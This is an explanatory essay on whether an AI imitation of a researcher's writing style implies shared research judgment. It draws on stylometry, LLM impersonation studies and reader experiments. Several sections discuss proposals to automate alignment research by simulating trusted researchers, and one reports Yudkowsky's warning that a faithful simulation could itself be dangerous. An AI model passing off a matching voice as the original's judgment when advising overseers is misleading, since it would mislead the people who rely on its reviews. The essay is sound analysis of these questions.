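# Style and judgment in simulated researchers: why a convincing voice is weak evidence of shared reasoning

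## What is the difference between sounding like a researcher and judging like one?

A simulated researcher is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular real researcher (the original) would. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since that body includes the writings of many scholars, a developer can steer the model towards those of one scholar. Some people ask such a simulation for comments on a draft, others hope to preserve the thinking of a scholar who may leave the field, and several writers in AI safety have proposed simulating trusted researchers in large numbers. All of them need to know how closely the simulation follows the original, and the quickest check is to read a few answers and ask whether they sound right.

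Style is how a text is worded, including its vocabulary, sentence structure, hedges, tone and punctuation, regardless of what the text argues. Research judgment consists of the choices a researcher makes about which problems to pursue, which evidence to trust, which explanation to prefer and when to stop. A voice-matching test scores a simulation by how much its text sounds like the researcher's own writing, so it measures style directly, while judgment can only be inferred from the score.

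Researchers often call judgment "taste". *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) places taste early in a project, when researchers choose which branches or extensions to put first, before any reliable short-term measure of success exists. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) treats taste as long-horizon judgment, because the advantage of the better direction shows up only in later work. A reader can therefore assess the wording of research advice immediately, but may have to wait months to find out whether the advice was good.

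### Two replies to one question

Margit Sauer is an invented researcher who studies how language models behave in different languages. Colleagues recognise her writing because she keeps her sentences short, bets small sums on her predictions, puts "my guess is" in front of nearly every claim and calls a lot of things boring. One of her students has trained a model, using only English text, to admit when it does not know an answer. The student tested the model in eleven other languages and found the same improvement in every one, which nobody expected. Sauer has to judge whether the group should drop its plans and spend three months on this result.

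Reply A reads: "My guess is this one's real, and I'd put twenty euros on it. Eleven out of eleven is not boring. Park the other project, take the three months and find out what carries it across. I could be wrong. I was wrong in March."

Reply B reads: "Don't start the three-month project yet. The improvement is nearly the same size in every language, although the model has seen far more text in some than in others. Real transfer should be uneven, so a flaw shared by all the tests is more likely. Find out whether the student translated every question from a single English set. If so, ask native speakers to write new questions in two of the languages and repeat the test. That takes about a week."

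Suppose the real Sauer would have made the decision in B, for the reason given there, but expressed it in the words of A. People who have worked with her know her for distrusting results that come out too even.

A reader who knows Sauer from her blog will very probably call A "more like" her, because the first sentence sounds like her and recognizing that takes only a memory of how she writes. To prefer B, the reader has to know how Sauer treats suspiciously even results and notice that the evenness matters here, which means doing part of her work. A close colleague might manage that, or might hesitate, as specialists did when philosophers mixed Daniel Dennett's own answers with a language model's.

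A program that scores wording would rank the replies the same way. Manifund's *Sideloading*, a grant application on a website where donors fund small projects, describes such a score, built from about 24 features of a person's writing. A model that simply plays the person scores about 63, the person's own text scores about 92, and repeated correction raises the model's score to between 80 and 90 or slightly higher. The applicant writes that nobody knows how often a copy's verdict on a new decision matches the person's. Reply A could score 90 for wording and still give a different verdict from the person's.

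### How a model comes to write like someone

Developers have two main ways of producing a simulated Sauer. In-context prompting gives the model instructions and sample texts at the time of use, without changing its parameters, the numbers set by training. Turchin and Sitelew (2024) built copies of living people this way in *Sideloading*. According to the paper's shorter online version, their method uses a file of facts about the person with the most predictive ones first, a file of chat logs as samples of style, and a long-term memory that the model searches as needed. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, which does change the parameters. The recipe in *Project MIRI as a Service* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation) is to collect everything a person has written, fine-tune the best available model on it, and repeat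 whenever a better model comes out.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) treats prompting and fine-tuning as two forms of conditioning, which narrows a model's predictions to the texts that would appear under some condition. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, referring to the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction that announced a full solution. They cautioned that they had obtained a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem, and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it. The label had changed the genre and confidence of the text, but nobody knew whether it had improved the reasoning.

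Style should be easier to reproduce than judgment because published work contains more evidence of it. Every sentence Sauer has published is a sample of her style, but her papers report the projects she finished and seldom the ones she gave up, or why. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* makes this point about published work in AI safety, which gives little insight into research step by step, and proposes that researchers record document histories, screens, meetings and spoken commentary so that later models can learn from the process. Turchin's rating of the copy of himself fits this pattern only in part. He gave it 70 percent for facts about his life, 20 percent for "vibe" (style and personality together) and near zero for brilliant insights, so by his standard the voice was also hard to reproduce in 2024.

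### Why anyone wants to simulate researchers

Most published proposals for simulating researchers concern AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. The field has few experienced researchers and may have little time, and many AI companies plan to hand much of the work to AI, which raises the question of whether to believe the results. Hubinger and colleagues proposed asking a model to predict the most useful things that humans would write. Their leading example was "humans doing AI safety research". They preferred humans as the target because a model that predicts another AI system's output will also reproduce that system's flaws.

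John Wentworth gives the simplest case for simulating researchers in *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, arguing that the simulations would do no worse than the researchers themselves and could run faster. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, suggests choosing outstanding thinkers from every ideological camp, training models to predict what they would do, and letting the models research and debate for a long time. He argues that, to the extent that the simulations are faithful, a developer who trusts them is at least as well off as one who trusts the people. The Manifund applicant adds that the judgment of senior alignment researchers is scarce and that the field loses it whenever one of them leaves. A good copy, the applicant argues, could review other people's proposals or check, at machine speed, whether a particular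 trusted person would approve of what an AI system is about to do.

These arguments work only if the simulation is faithful in the ways that make people trust the person. People trust Sauer because she would have asked about the translated questions. A thousand copies of a simulation that gives reply A would cheerfully recommend the same three months of wasted work, with her reputation behind every recommendation. A developer who matches only her voice gets none of the benefit and makes the mistakes harder to spot.

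Even advocates of simulating researchers see limits. Wentworth calls it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He distinguishes simulating a researcher who goes on working in a stable environment from predicting that researcher's next posts, which is what people usually have in mind. A predictor has the least to go on when a post contains ideas nobody has had yet, and those are the posts worth having. In the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer sketched a chain in which a simulation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, does three months of work and builds a simulation capable of six months, which builds the next. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could train an actress to play him without her becoming dangerous. Clymer later called the chain probably very suboptimal and said he had meant it as an illustration. If Yudkowsky is right, a simulation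 that judged like him would pose its own safety problem, and one that only sounded like him would be safe but of little use.

### Style, judgment and competence

People who call a simulation "good" may mean that it sounds like the original, that it decides like the original, or that it decides well. Deciding well is competence, which doesn't depend on any particular person. *The Tasteful Agent* defines the better choice as the direction with the higher expected score, E[*U* | *h*, *c*], where *h* is the situation so far, *c* is a possible direction and *U* is a score of what the later work turns up. A simulation of Sauer has faithful judgment if it chooses the direction she would choose in situation *h*, for the reasons she would give. The two standards agree when Sauer is right, but when she has a blind spot, a faithful simulation repeats her mistake and a competent one avoids it.

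A reply can also sound like a researcher but differ from her judgment when several choices are reasonable. For example, another reply in Sauer's voice might advise sending the model to a group in Helsinki that employs native speakers, and carrying on with the planned project while they repeat the test. Many good researchers would do that, but Sauer would not, because she never shares a doubtful result with outsiders.

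| | Sounds like Sauer | Decides as Sauer would | Decides well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | yes | no | no |
| Reply B | no | yes | yes |
| The Helsinki reply | yes | no | yes |

A strong model in late 2026 would probably give the Helsinki reply. Models have become good at parts of research without imitating anybody. Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers devise training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. Models are weaker at open-ended choices. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that they share much of a research community's sense of direction but seldom arrive at the concrete approaches the community goes on to take. A model like this, using Sauer's phrases, can give the answer that her field would give on average. Nothing in that answer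 looks wrong, so a reader has no reason to ask whether Sauer would give it.

Models can even become more capable while getting worse at imitating a particular person. The essayist Gwern writes in *Guardian Angels* (2026) that GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to have a better grasp of "Gwern" than GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026. He says the newer model is about a hundred times larger, far more intelligent, and has millions more words of his to draw on. He blames the training that turns a model into a polite general assistant. The comparison is only his impression of how well the models imitate him, and he has a stake in the diagnosis because he runs a start-up that aims to build personalised models by continued training.

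Loose terms make this distinction harder to follow. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system meant to answer as a given scientist would, comes with a "style-based" test in which a model reads an author's recent papers and picks, from ten summaries, the one that describes the author's next paper. But another language model wrote the summaries, so little of the author's wording remains, and the test measures the choice of a problem, which is judgment. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, scores habits of wording separately from strategic preferences for 217 researchers.

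### How much a voice is worth

The clearest measurement of the gap between how simulated people speak and how they decide comes from sales conversations. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages were only 0.09 of a step too close to buying. For those who did not, the error was 0.40, and the simulator expressed resistance about half as often as the real customers had.

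Chen next told the simulator that it might be bored, curt or impatient. The average error fell to a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, because the simulator now made the buyers reluctant too. Reply A similarly copies Sauer's manner without her judgment, putting her phrase "my guess is" in front of a claim she would have doubted outright. The parallel has limits, since Chen's simulators worked from a demographic profile and a chat log, while a simulated researcher can draw on decades of papers.

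A convincing voice is some evidence of shared reasoning, because those papers contain Sauer's arguments as well as her phrases. A model that has learned her phrases from them has at least been exposed to her arguments. Hedges are partly style and partly judgment. Sauer's choice to write "my guess is" or leave it out shows which claims she regards as settled, so a simulation that puts the hedge in the right places across many topics has learned some of her judgment.

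A convincing voice is weaker evidence of shared judgment the more often imitators without that judgment also get the voice right. Suppose one imitator in five judges as Sauer does. If those imitators reproduce her voice 90 percent of the time and the others 30 percent, as might be true of human understudies who must study her for years, then hearing the right voice raises the chance of shared judgment from 20 to 43 percent. If the figures are 95 and 85 percent, the chance rises only to about 22 percent. All these numbers are made up, but the second pair is the one to worry about with a model that can imitate almost any voice when asked.

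## Can an author be identified without reading the argument?

Scholars often try to settle disputed authorship by counting a text's most common words and ignoring its argument. This is the main technique of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. It works best on function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "upon", because their frequencies vary more by author than by subject.

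Juola (2020), in *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics*, uses a table setting to show how writers differ in small choices. One writer puts the fork "to the left of the plate", while others put it "on the left", "at the left" or "at the left side". These phrases mean the same thing, and readers may not remember which one they saw. Neither age, gender nor region seems to explain the difference. Function words make up roughly half of ordinary English prose, so even a short essay contains hundreds of these choices, whatever its subject. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) adds that writers find them hard to control consistently. A novelist can decide never to write "whilst" again, but few could keep their use of "of" low throughout a book.

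### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays under the name "Publius", urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written twelve of them. The content gave historians little help in settling the dispute, because both men were arguing for ratification.

In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared the disputed essays with essays of known authorship. By Juola's account, they found that Hamilton wrote "while" and Madison "whilst", and that frequent use of "by" usually indicated Madison, while frequent use of "to" indicated Hamilton. The single word that best distinguished the two was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in a thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

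On average, Hamilton would use "upon" six times in a 2,000-word essay, and Madison once in three such essays. If the word appeared independently at a steady rate, Hamilton would leave it out of about 0.25 percent of such essays (e⁻⁶) and Madison out of about 72 percent (e^(−1/3)). The absence of "upon" would then be about 290 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay. The true ratio is lower because uses of a word tend to cluster, but Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence from thirty words. Ten words that each favour Madison by only two to one would together favour him by 1,024 to one if they varied independently. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve essays, and later studies strongly support them.

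The method has also passed a test where the author could confirm the answer. In 2013 a British newspaper asked Juola whether J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a novel published under a pseudonym. He compared it with her other novels and with novels by three other writers, using word lengths, the hundred most frequent words, overall vocabulary and pairs of adjacent words. Rowling was consistently the most likely author of the four. He told the newspaper, and the next day she admitted she had written it.

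### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace picked their words by hand for two particular men. In 2002 John Burrows, a literary scholar, proposed a general measure of distance between texts, which needs no hand-picking. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) calls his measure, Delta, and its variants the standard baseline of the field. To compute it, an analyst:

1. chooses the *n* most common words in the whole collection of texts, often a hundred or more;
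2. divides the count of each word in each text by the length of the text, which gives its relative frequency *f*;
3. finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each word's frequency across the collection, and turns every frequency into a z-score, *z* = (*f* − μ) / σ, the number of standard deviations by which the text lies above or below the average;
4. takes the difference between the z-scores of the disputed text and of a candidate author, word by word, ignores the sign, and averages: Δ = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*(text) − *z*(author)|.

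The candidate with the smallest Δ is the likeliest author.

Suppose an editor has an unsigned referee report and knows that it came from one of two invented researchers, either Margit Sauer from the previous section or her colleague Tomas Brandt. The editor counts how often three particular words appear in it. All rates are per thousand words.

| Word | Collection mean | Standard deviation | Report | Sauer | Brandt |
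|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 62 | 68 | 60 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The report's z-scores are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Sauer's are 0.8, 0.6 and −1.0, so her Delta is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4. Brandt's are 0, 0 and 1.5, so his is (0.2 + 0.2 + 2.3) / 3 = 0.9. The report is closer to Sauer. Without step 3 it would be closer to Brandt, because the average raw difference is 2.7 for Sauer and 1.8 for Brandt. "The" is so common that its ordinary variation outweighs the difference in "but", the one word on which the two researchers really differ.

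Delta always finds a nearest candidate, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) proposes turning the distances into probabilities by computing e^(−20Δ) for each candidate and scaling the results to sum to one. In the example, Sauer would get 99.995 percent, which is more confidence than three words can justify. The figure depends on the constant 20, which the analyst chooses, and on the assumption that Sauer or Brandt must be the author. Attribution among a fixed set of candidates with plenty of text is broadly a solved problem, according to a 2009 survey by Koppel, Schler and Argamon, but open sets of candidates, changes of genre and very short texts remain harder. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) notes that no version of Delta performs best on every collection.

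### Style or topic?

A program can name the right author by recognizing the subject matter instead of the style. If only one journalist in the collection covers football, the program can identify her by the word "goal" without detecting anything about how she writes.

Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, designed an experiment to detect when a program identifies authors by topic instead of style. They collected 508 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers on four topics, drew 12 writers at a time and split them into two groups of six. During training, the program saw the first group only on one topic, say politics, and the second group only on another, say society. For the test, they switched the topics. A program that goes by topic will attribute a society article by a first-group writer to someone in the second group. A program that only fails to tell two styles apart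 will often pick a wrong writer from the right group. They repeated this for 100 random arrangements of writers and topics.

| What the program used | Correct | Wrong writer, right group | Wrong writer, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and short word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Part-of-speech sequences and 371 stylometric features | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% |
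| BERT | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| RoBERTa | 39.8% | 13.1% | 47.1% |
| Random guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Part-of-speech sequences keep only the grammar, for example article, adjective, noun. A random guesser would put about 55 percent of its mistakes in the other group, because that group has six wrong names and the right group has five. With part-of-speech sequences and stylometric features, the share was 59 percent, so the switch of topics misled the program very little. With word sequences, the share was 79 percent. The researchers got the best result, 83.3 percent correct, by adding the grammatical features to word sequences in which they had masked the rarer words.

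BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that were pretrained on large amounts of text, did poorly. The researchers suggest that such models represent words with the same meaning in nearly the same way. This would obscure clues to the author's identity, such as whether they write "color" or "colour".

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a small language model from scratch on each of eight novelists and checked which model best predicted a book that none of them had been trained on. With the full text, the model trained on the book's author always predicted it best. With function words only, the models learned reliable differences for five of the eight novelists, with content words only for six, and with parts of speech only for three. Function words therefore carry much of an author's identity, but far from all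 of it. The experiment did not switch topics between authors, however, so some of the differences in content words may reflect subject matter.

An author's style profile varies from one work to the next, even when the content is removed. In *Problems of Authorship Classification*, Válek and Hajič (2023) replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 210 Czech books by 23 authors with grammatical labels. Their program identified the author of passages of about a thousand words with 96 percent accuracy when it had trained on other passages from the same books. On books it had never seen, accuracy fell to between 77 and 92 percent, depending on which books they held back. Some of what looks like an author's style is therefore specific to one book, and a profile of Sauer drawn from her blog might fit her papers badly for the same reason.

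Today's language models no longer do poorly at attribution. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, with no list of candidates and no web access. It named the right reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 reviews. But the model could read the whole review, including the reviewer's complaints, so it may not have relied on style alone. Rewording a text with AI only partly hid the author, because clues in the content remained. For example, a reviewer who asks every author for the same missing experiment can be recognised by that judgment as well as by style.

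### Matching the markers

Stylometry can often identify an author from words that carry almost none of the argument, so an imitator who matches the author's use of those words can argue anything and still resemble the author by this measure. Suppose Sauer writes a 2,000-word memo recommending a project, and somebody reverses the recommendation by inserting a single "not". The rate of "not" rises by half a word per thousand. If its standard deviation across the collection is two per thousand, its z-score changes by 0.25, and a Delta averaged over 150 words changes by less than 0.002, compared with the gap of 0.5 between Sauer and Brandt in the example.

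People can change their own stylistic markers, at least a little. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated an earlier study in which volunteers wrote about their day in the manner of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. A standard program choosing among ten candidates identified 22 percent of the imitators and 37 percent of a control group who wrote normally. The groups were small (17 imitators and 21 controls), and the experiment measured whether volunteers could avoid being identified, which is easier than matching someone else's style.

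A murder case shows why acquiring another writer's style is hard. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and for almost three years sent emails to her family and friends in her name. Zeng and Nini (2026) recount in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* that he had noticed how often she used semicolons and put them into his forgeries. Forensic linguists could still tell the two writers apart because Debbie used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

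### The "Funeral Elegy"

Stylistic markers can mislead even when no one is imitating another writer. In 1612 a London printer issued *A Funeral Elegy*, a poem in memory of William Peter, a murdered Devon gentleman, signed only "W.S." The literary scholar Donald Foster argued in *Elegy by W.S.* (1989) that the poet might be Shakespeare, and by the mid-1990s he was confident of it. His evidence was largely stylistic, including rare words that the poem shared with the plays and habits of grammar and verse. The attribution made the front page of the *New York Times*, and three major American editions of Shakespeare printed the poem.

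In 2002 Gilles Monsarrat, who had helped edit the poems of the dramatist John Ford, published a detailed comparison showing that the elegy shared phrases and ideas with Ford's work. Foster accepted the argument and publicly withdrew his attribution.

Counting words can still be useful. Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza, using different statistical tests, had already reported that the poem lay outside Shakespeare's range and closer to Ford's. Foster gave the resemblance too much weight. Shakespeare left so much writing that a search for shared words and constructions will find some in almost any serious poem of the period, and those matches mean little unless the real author's work has been searched as closely. Monsarrat knew what Ford tended to think about death and virtue as well as how he phrased it. Somebody who checked a simulated Sauer only against her own papers would risk Foster's mistake.

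### Hedges as statements about evidence

Style and judgment overlap, although the argument so far has treated style as something an imitator can copy without judgment. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe each author by two probability distributions, one over what the author tends to write about and one over how the author would word given content. Readers see only finished texts, which mix the two. The researchers assume that language models, too, separate style from content only in part. Their method suppresses the strongest content signals inside a model and keeps the rest, because earlier methods that removed content aggressively lost information that helps identify authors. It beat the best earlier attribution method by up to 29 percent.

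Style and judgment overlap most clearly in a researcher's hedges. Sauer's are part of her style, but they also mark the claims she regards as unsettled. If a memo of hers makes ten claims and puts "my guess is" in front of eight, a colleague will rely on the other two when planning. Suppose a simulation has learned to hedge eight claims in ten, but chooses them at random. Its chance of leaving the same two claims unhedged is one in 45. In the other 44 cases it misstates the evidence in her voice, presenting at least one doubtful claim as settled and at least one settled claim as doubtful.

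The model may also add its own hedges. When Desai and colleagues asked strong models how they recognised texts by other models, their explanations described GPT's news articles as hedging their claims and cited hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose. A cautious phrase in a simulated memo might reflect the evidence, Sauer's style or the underlying model's default style, and a reader cannot tell which from the phrase alone.

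A reader can find a misplaced hedge by checking it against what Sauer believed, but a function-word profile can't show the error because it records only how often each word appears in the text, not where.

### How closely do models match individual writers?

Models reproduce a private person's style less well than their fluency suggests. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 people and a summary of what to write next. A trained classifier then tried to match each imitation to one of the real writers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations, the classifier's top five guesses included the imitated writer for 92 percent of news articles, 60 percent of emails, 44 percent of blog posts and 36 percent of forum posts.

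The news figure is weaker evidence of imitated style than it seems, because it was still 88 percent when the same model wrote from the summary alone, with no samples of the journalist's writing. Journalists cover distinct subjects, and the classifier was using the subject, as in the topic-switching experiment. The samples did matter for emails, where the figure was 29 percent without them. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

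Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text in the style of many different people, so that topic couldn't help identify the author. They tested the results with six methods that forensic linguists and computer scientists use to decide whether one person wrote two texts. The methods mostly rejected the imitations as the work of the people imitated, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a single sentence of instruction. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected writing by other people. The researchers attribute this partly to vocabulary, which was more varied and less predictable in GPT-4o's imitations than in the writing of the people it imitated.

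The newest of these measurements, by Gupta and Ishihara (2026) in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, covers six later models. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one of them and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. On their measure of distance between texts, two reviews by the same person are about 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people about 0.37. An imitation passed if it was within 0.265 of the originals.

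| Model | Average distance | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples, even when told not to copy, while the reviewers' own texts had 58 sentences in common. One reviewer had complained of "a few things I didn't like about the oven", and Gemini's imitation repeated the complaint about a product that nobody had used. Copying the wording also copies the claims, so a simulated Sauer that works this way might write "I was wrong in March" whether or not anything went wrong in March.

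Gupta and Ishihara also found that reviewers were easier to imitate when their own samples resembled one another, while an unusual style made no reliable difference. Sauer's consistency would therefore make her easier to imitate, and her odd phrases would not protect her.

These three studies probably understate what a developer could do with a well-known researcher. They used only prompts, short samples and mostly unknown writers, and newer models have since replaced all the models they tested. Models fine-tuned on an author's books can do better. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) report in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* that theirs reproduced the distinctive patterns of Dickens, Austen and other nineteenth-century novelists. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 78 percent of public peer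 reviews by people it rated as well known to it, but fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it said it did not know. Recognising a writer is a different task from writing like one, but a model that can identify a researcher from her unsigned reviews has far more information about her than three product reviews would provide.

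## What do readers go by when they decide who wrote a text?

Human readers judge who wrote a text by what they notice, such as a favourite phrase, the amount of dialogue, a typo or an opinion, whereas a program that compares two texts can count every "of" and "upon". In several experiments, people had to name an author, choose the better imitation of one, or tell a person's writing from a machine's. Their answers and the reasons they gave show which features readers rely on and how often those features mislead them.

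### Two authors and an anonymous story

In *How can I Attribute this Text?*, Rebora gave readers the kind of problem that stylometry usually solves. Participants read two *Harry Potter* stories by amateur writers, under the names Anne and Rose, and then decided which of the two had written a third story. The stories averaged about 1,500 words, and Rebora used three control questions to check whether participants had read them. Rose was the correct answer, and 60.56 percent of participants chose her.

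In Rebora's experiment, 60.56 percent of participants chose the right author. That is 86 of 142, the number of participants given in the short abstract. The long abstract gives 162, which cannot produce that percentage. Guessing would produce a result this good in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments, so the readers had noticed something. Still, about four in ten chose the wrong author, and education made no visible difference, from undergraduates to young researchers.

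Rebora also ran the three stories through 12,793 stylometric analyses, combining eleven measures of distance (the family that includes Burrows's Delta) with every list of the most common words, from the top one to the top 1,163. Rose was the answer in 87.11 percent of them. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the analyses are variants of one method applied to one puzzle. The 87 percent measures how little the answer depends on the settings, and most of the analyses might have failed on another set of three stories. The readers also faced only this one puzzle.

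The eighty-three participants who explained their choice were not much more accurate than the rest. Some had noticed the dialogue. The programs detected it too, through its effect on common words. Rose's story and the anonymous one both use "I" more than average and "he" less, which Rebora attributes to a larger share of dialogue. But an author chooses how much dialogue each story needs, and Rose's next one might have none.

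### Introductions on the same subject

Readers of fan fiction can recognise a writer by favourite characters and plots as well as by style. Researchers who develop software for analysing scientific papers tried to rule out subject matter as a clue. They took roughly the first 400 characters (about sixty words) of introductions to single-author biomedical articles, matched each excerpt with four others on nearly the same topic, and asked judges to rank the four by how closely their style resembled the first. They told the judges that one of the four had the same author as the first, but in a third of the 66 tasks none did. In the other tasks, random guessing would put the right excerpt first a quarter of the time.

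Fifty-six people from 29 countries ranked the passages through a crowdsourcing site, three to a task. All three gave the same rank to 26 of the 264 passages, and no two agreed on 78. Random ranking would produce about 16 and 99, so the judges agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. When the researchers simulated random judges, the simulated judges agreed more than the real ones in 28 percent of the simulations.

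The researchers then tried the task themselves. Three ranked by style, and the fourth, who ranked by facts, did worst, presumably because the topics matched so closely. Their notes list small cues such as "can't" against "cannot", a comma before the last item of a list, or "Indeed" at the start of a sentence. One researcher complained that a journal's house rules can hide such habits. Another cue was numerical precision. Some authors write "528,000 cases" and others "approximately 500,000". This choice is partly a matter of judgment, because the author who writes 528,000 has decided to trust the source to the nearest thousand.

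Sixty words is very little to go on, and the attempt provides no evidence about readers who know an author well. It does suggest that readers who don't know the author and can't go by the subject can see almost no other clues.

### Imitations of famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran the largest experiment on whether a model can capture a particular writer's voice, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes 75 dollars for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of fifty acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf. For each passage, the writers received twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen, and they had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and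 Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, participants also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style and voice. When judging quality, they saw only the pair. The experiment produced 10,920 judgments.

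The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of thirty living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left out the passages the copy would later have to imitate.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If readers choose the machine's passage 74 percent of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the human passage's odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, about 8. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that readers preferred the human passage. In a choice between two passages, the odds ratio is the square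 of the ordinary odds, so it can make a preference look stronger than it is. A ratio of 8.16, for example, means that readers chose the machine's passage about three times in four, but it could be misread as eight times in nine.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Machine chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
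| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The researchers give the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the others follow from the ratios in the same way. The two halves of the table cover different sets of authors, one of fifty and one of thirty. When the researchers compared the two methods author by author, fine-tuning raised the machine's share of choices by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality.

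With prompted models, the trained writers clearly preferred the human imitations, while the general readers saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the machine's prose. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on style was 0.58, compared with 0.10 among the general readers.

The trained writers were partly reacting to signs of machine prose in general. The more confident a commercial detection program was that a machine had written a passage, the less likely the writers were to choose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that effect. The program flagged 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models, where clichés no longer had a measurable effect. Fine-tuning had removed the signs the writers used to recognise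 an imitation, and they then preferred the machine's version to their colleagues' work.

Good imitation was also cheap. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though a person would still need to steer and edit the model's text. The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had written made almost no difference to how readers rated the imitation. For these authors, then, the results don't support the hope that more text would improve a simulation's judgment by improving its imitation. All 30 had published books, so the finding may not extend to a researcher with a dozen papers.

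The experiment measured style and quality, but it could not measure an author's choices. Every writer, human or machine, received a summary of the content, so nobody had to decide what Han Kang would write about or leave out. An equivalent test for Sauer would give two imitators the advice in reply B and ask readers which of them worded it more like her. The organiser would already have made Sauer's decision for both of them. Readers also compared the machine only with another imitator, never with the author, so the results do not show whether anyone would mistake the machine's passage for Han Kang's own.

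### Human or machine?

In other experiments, readers judge only whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and most can hardly tell. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent.

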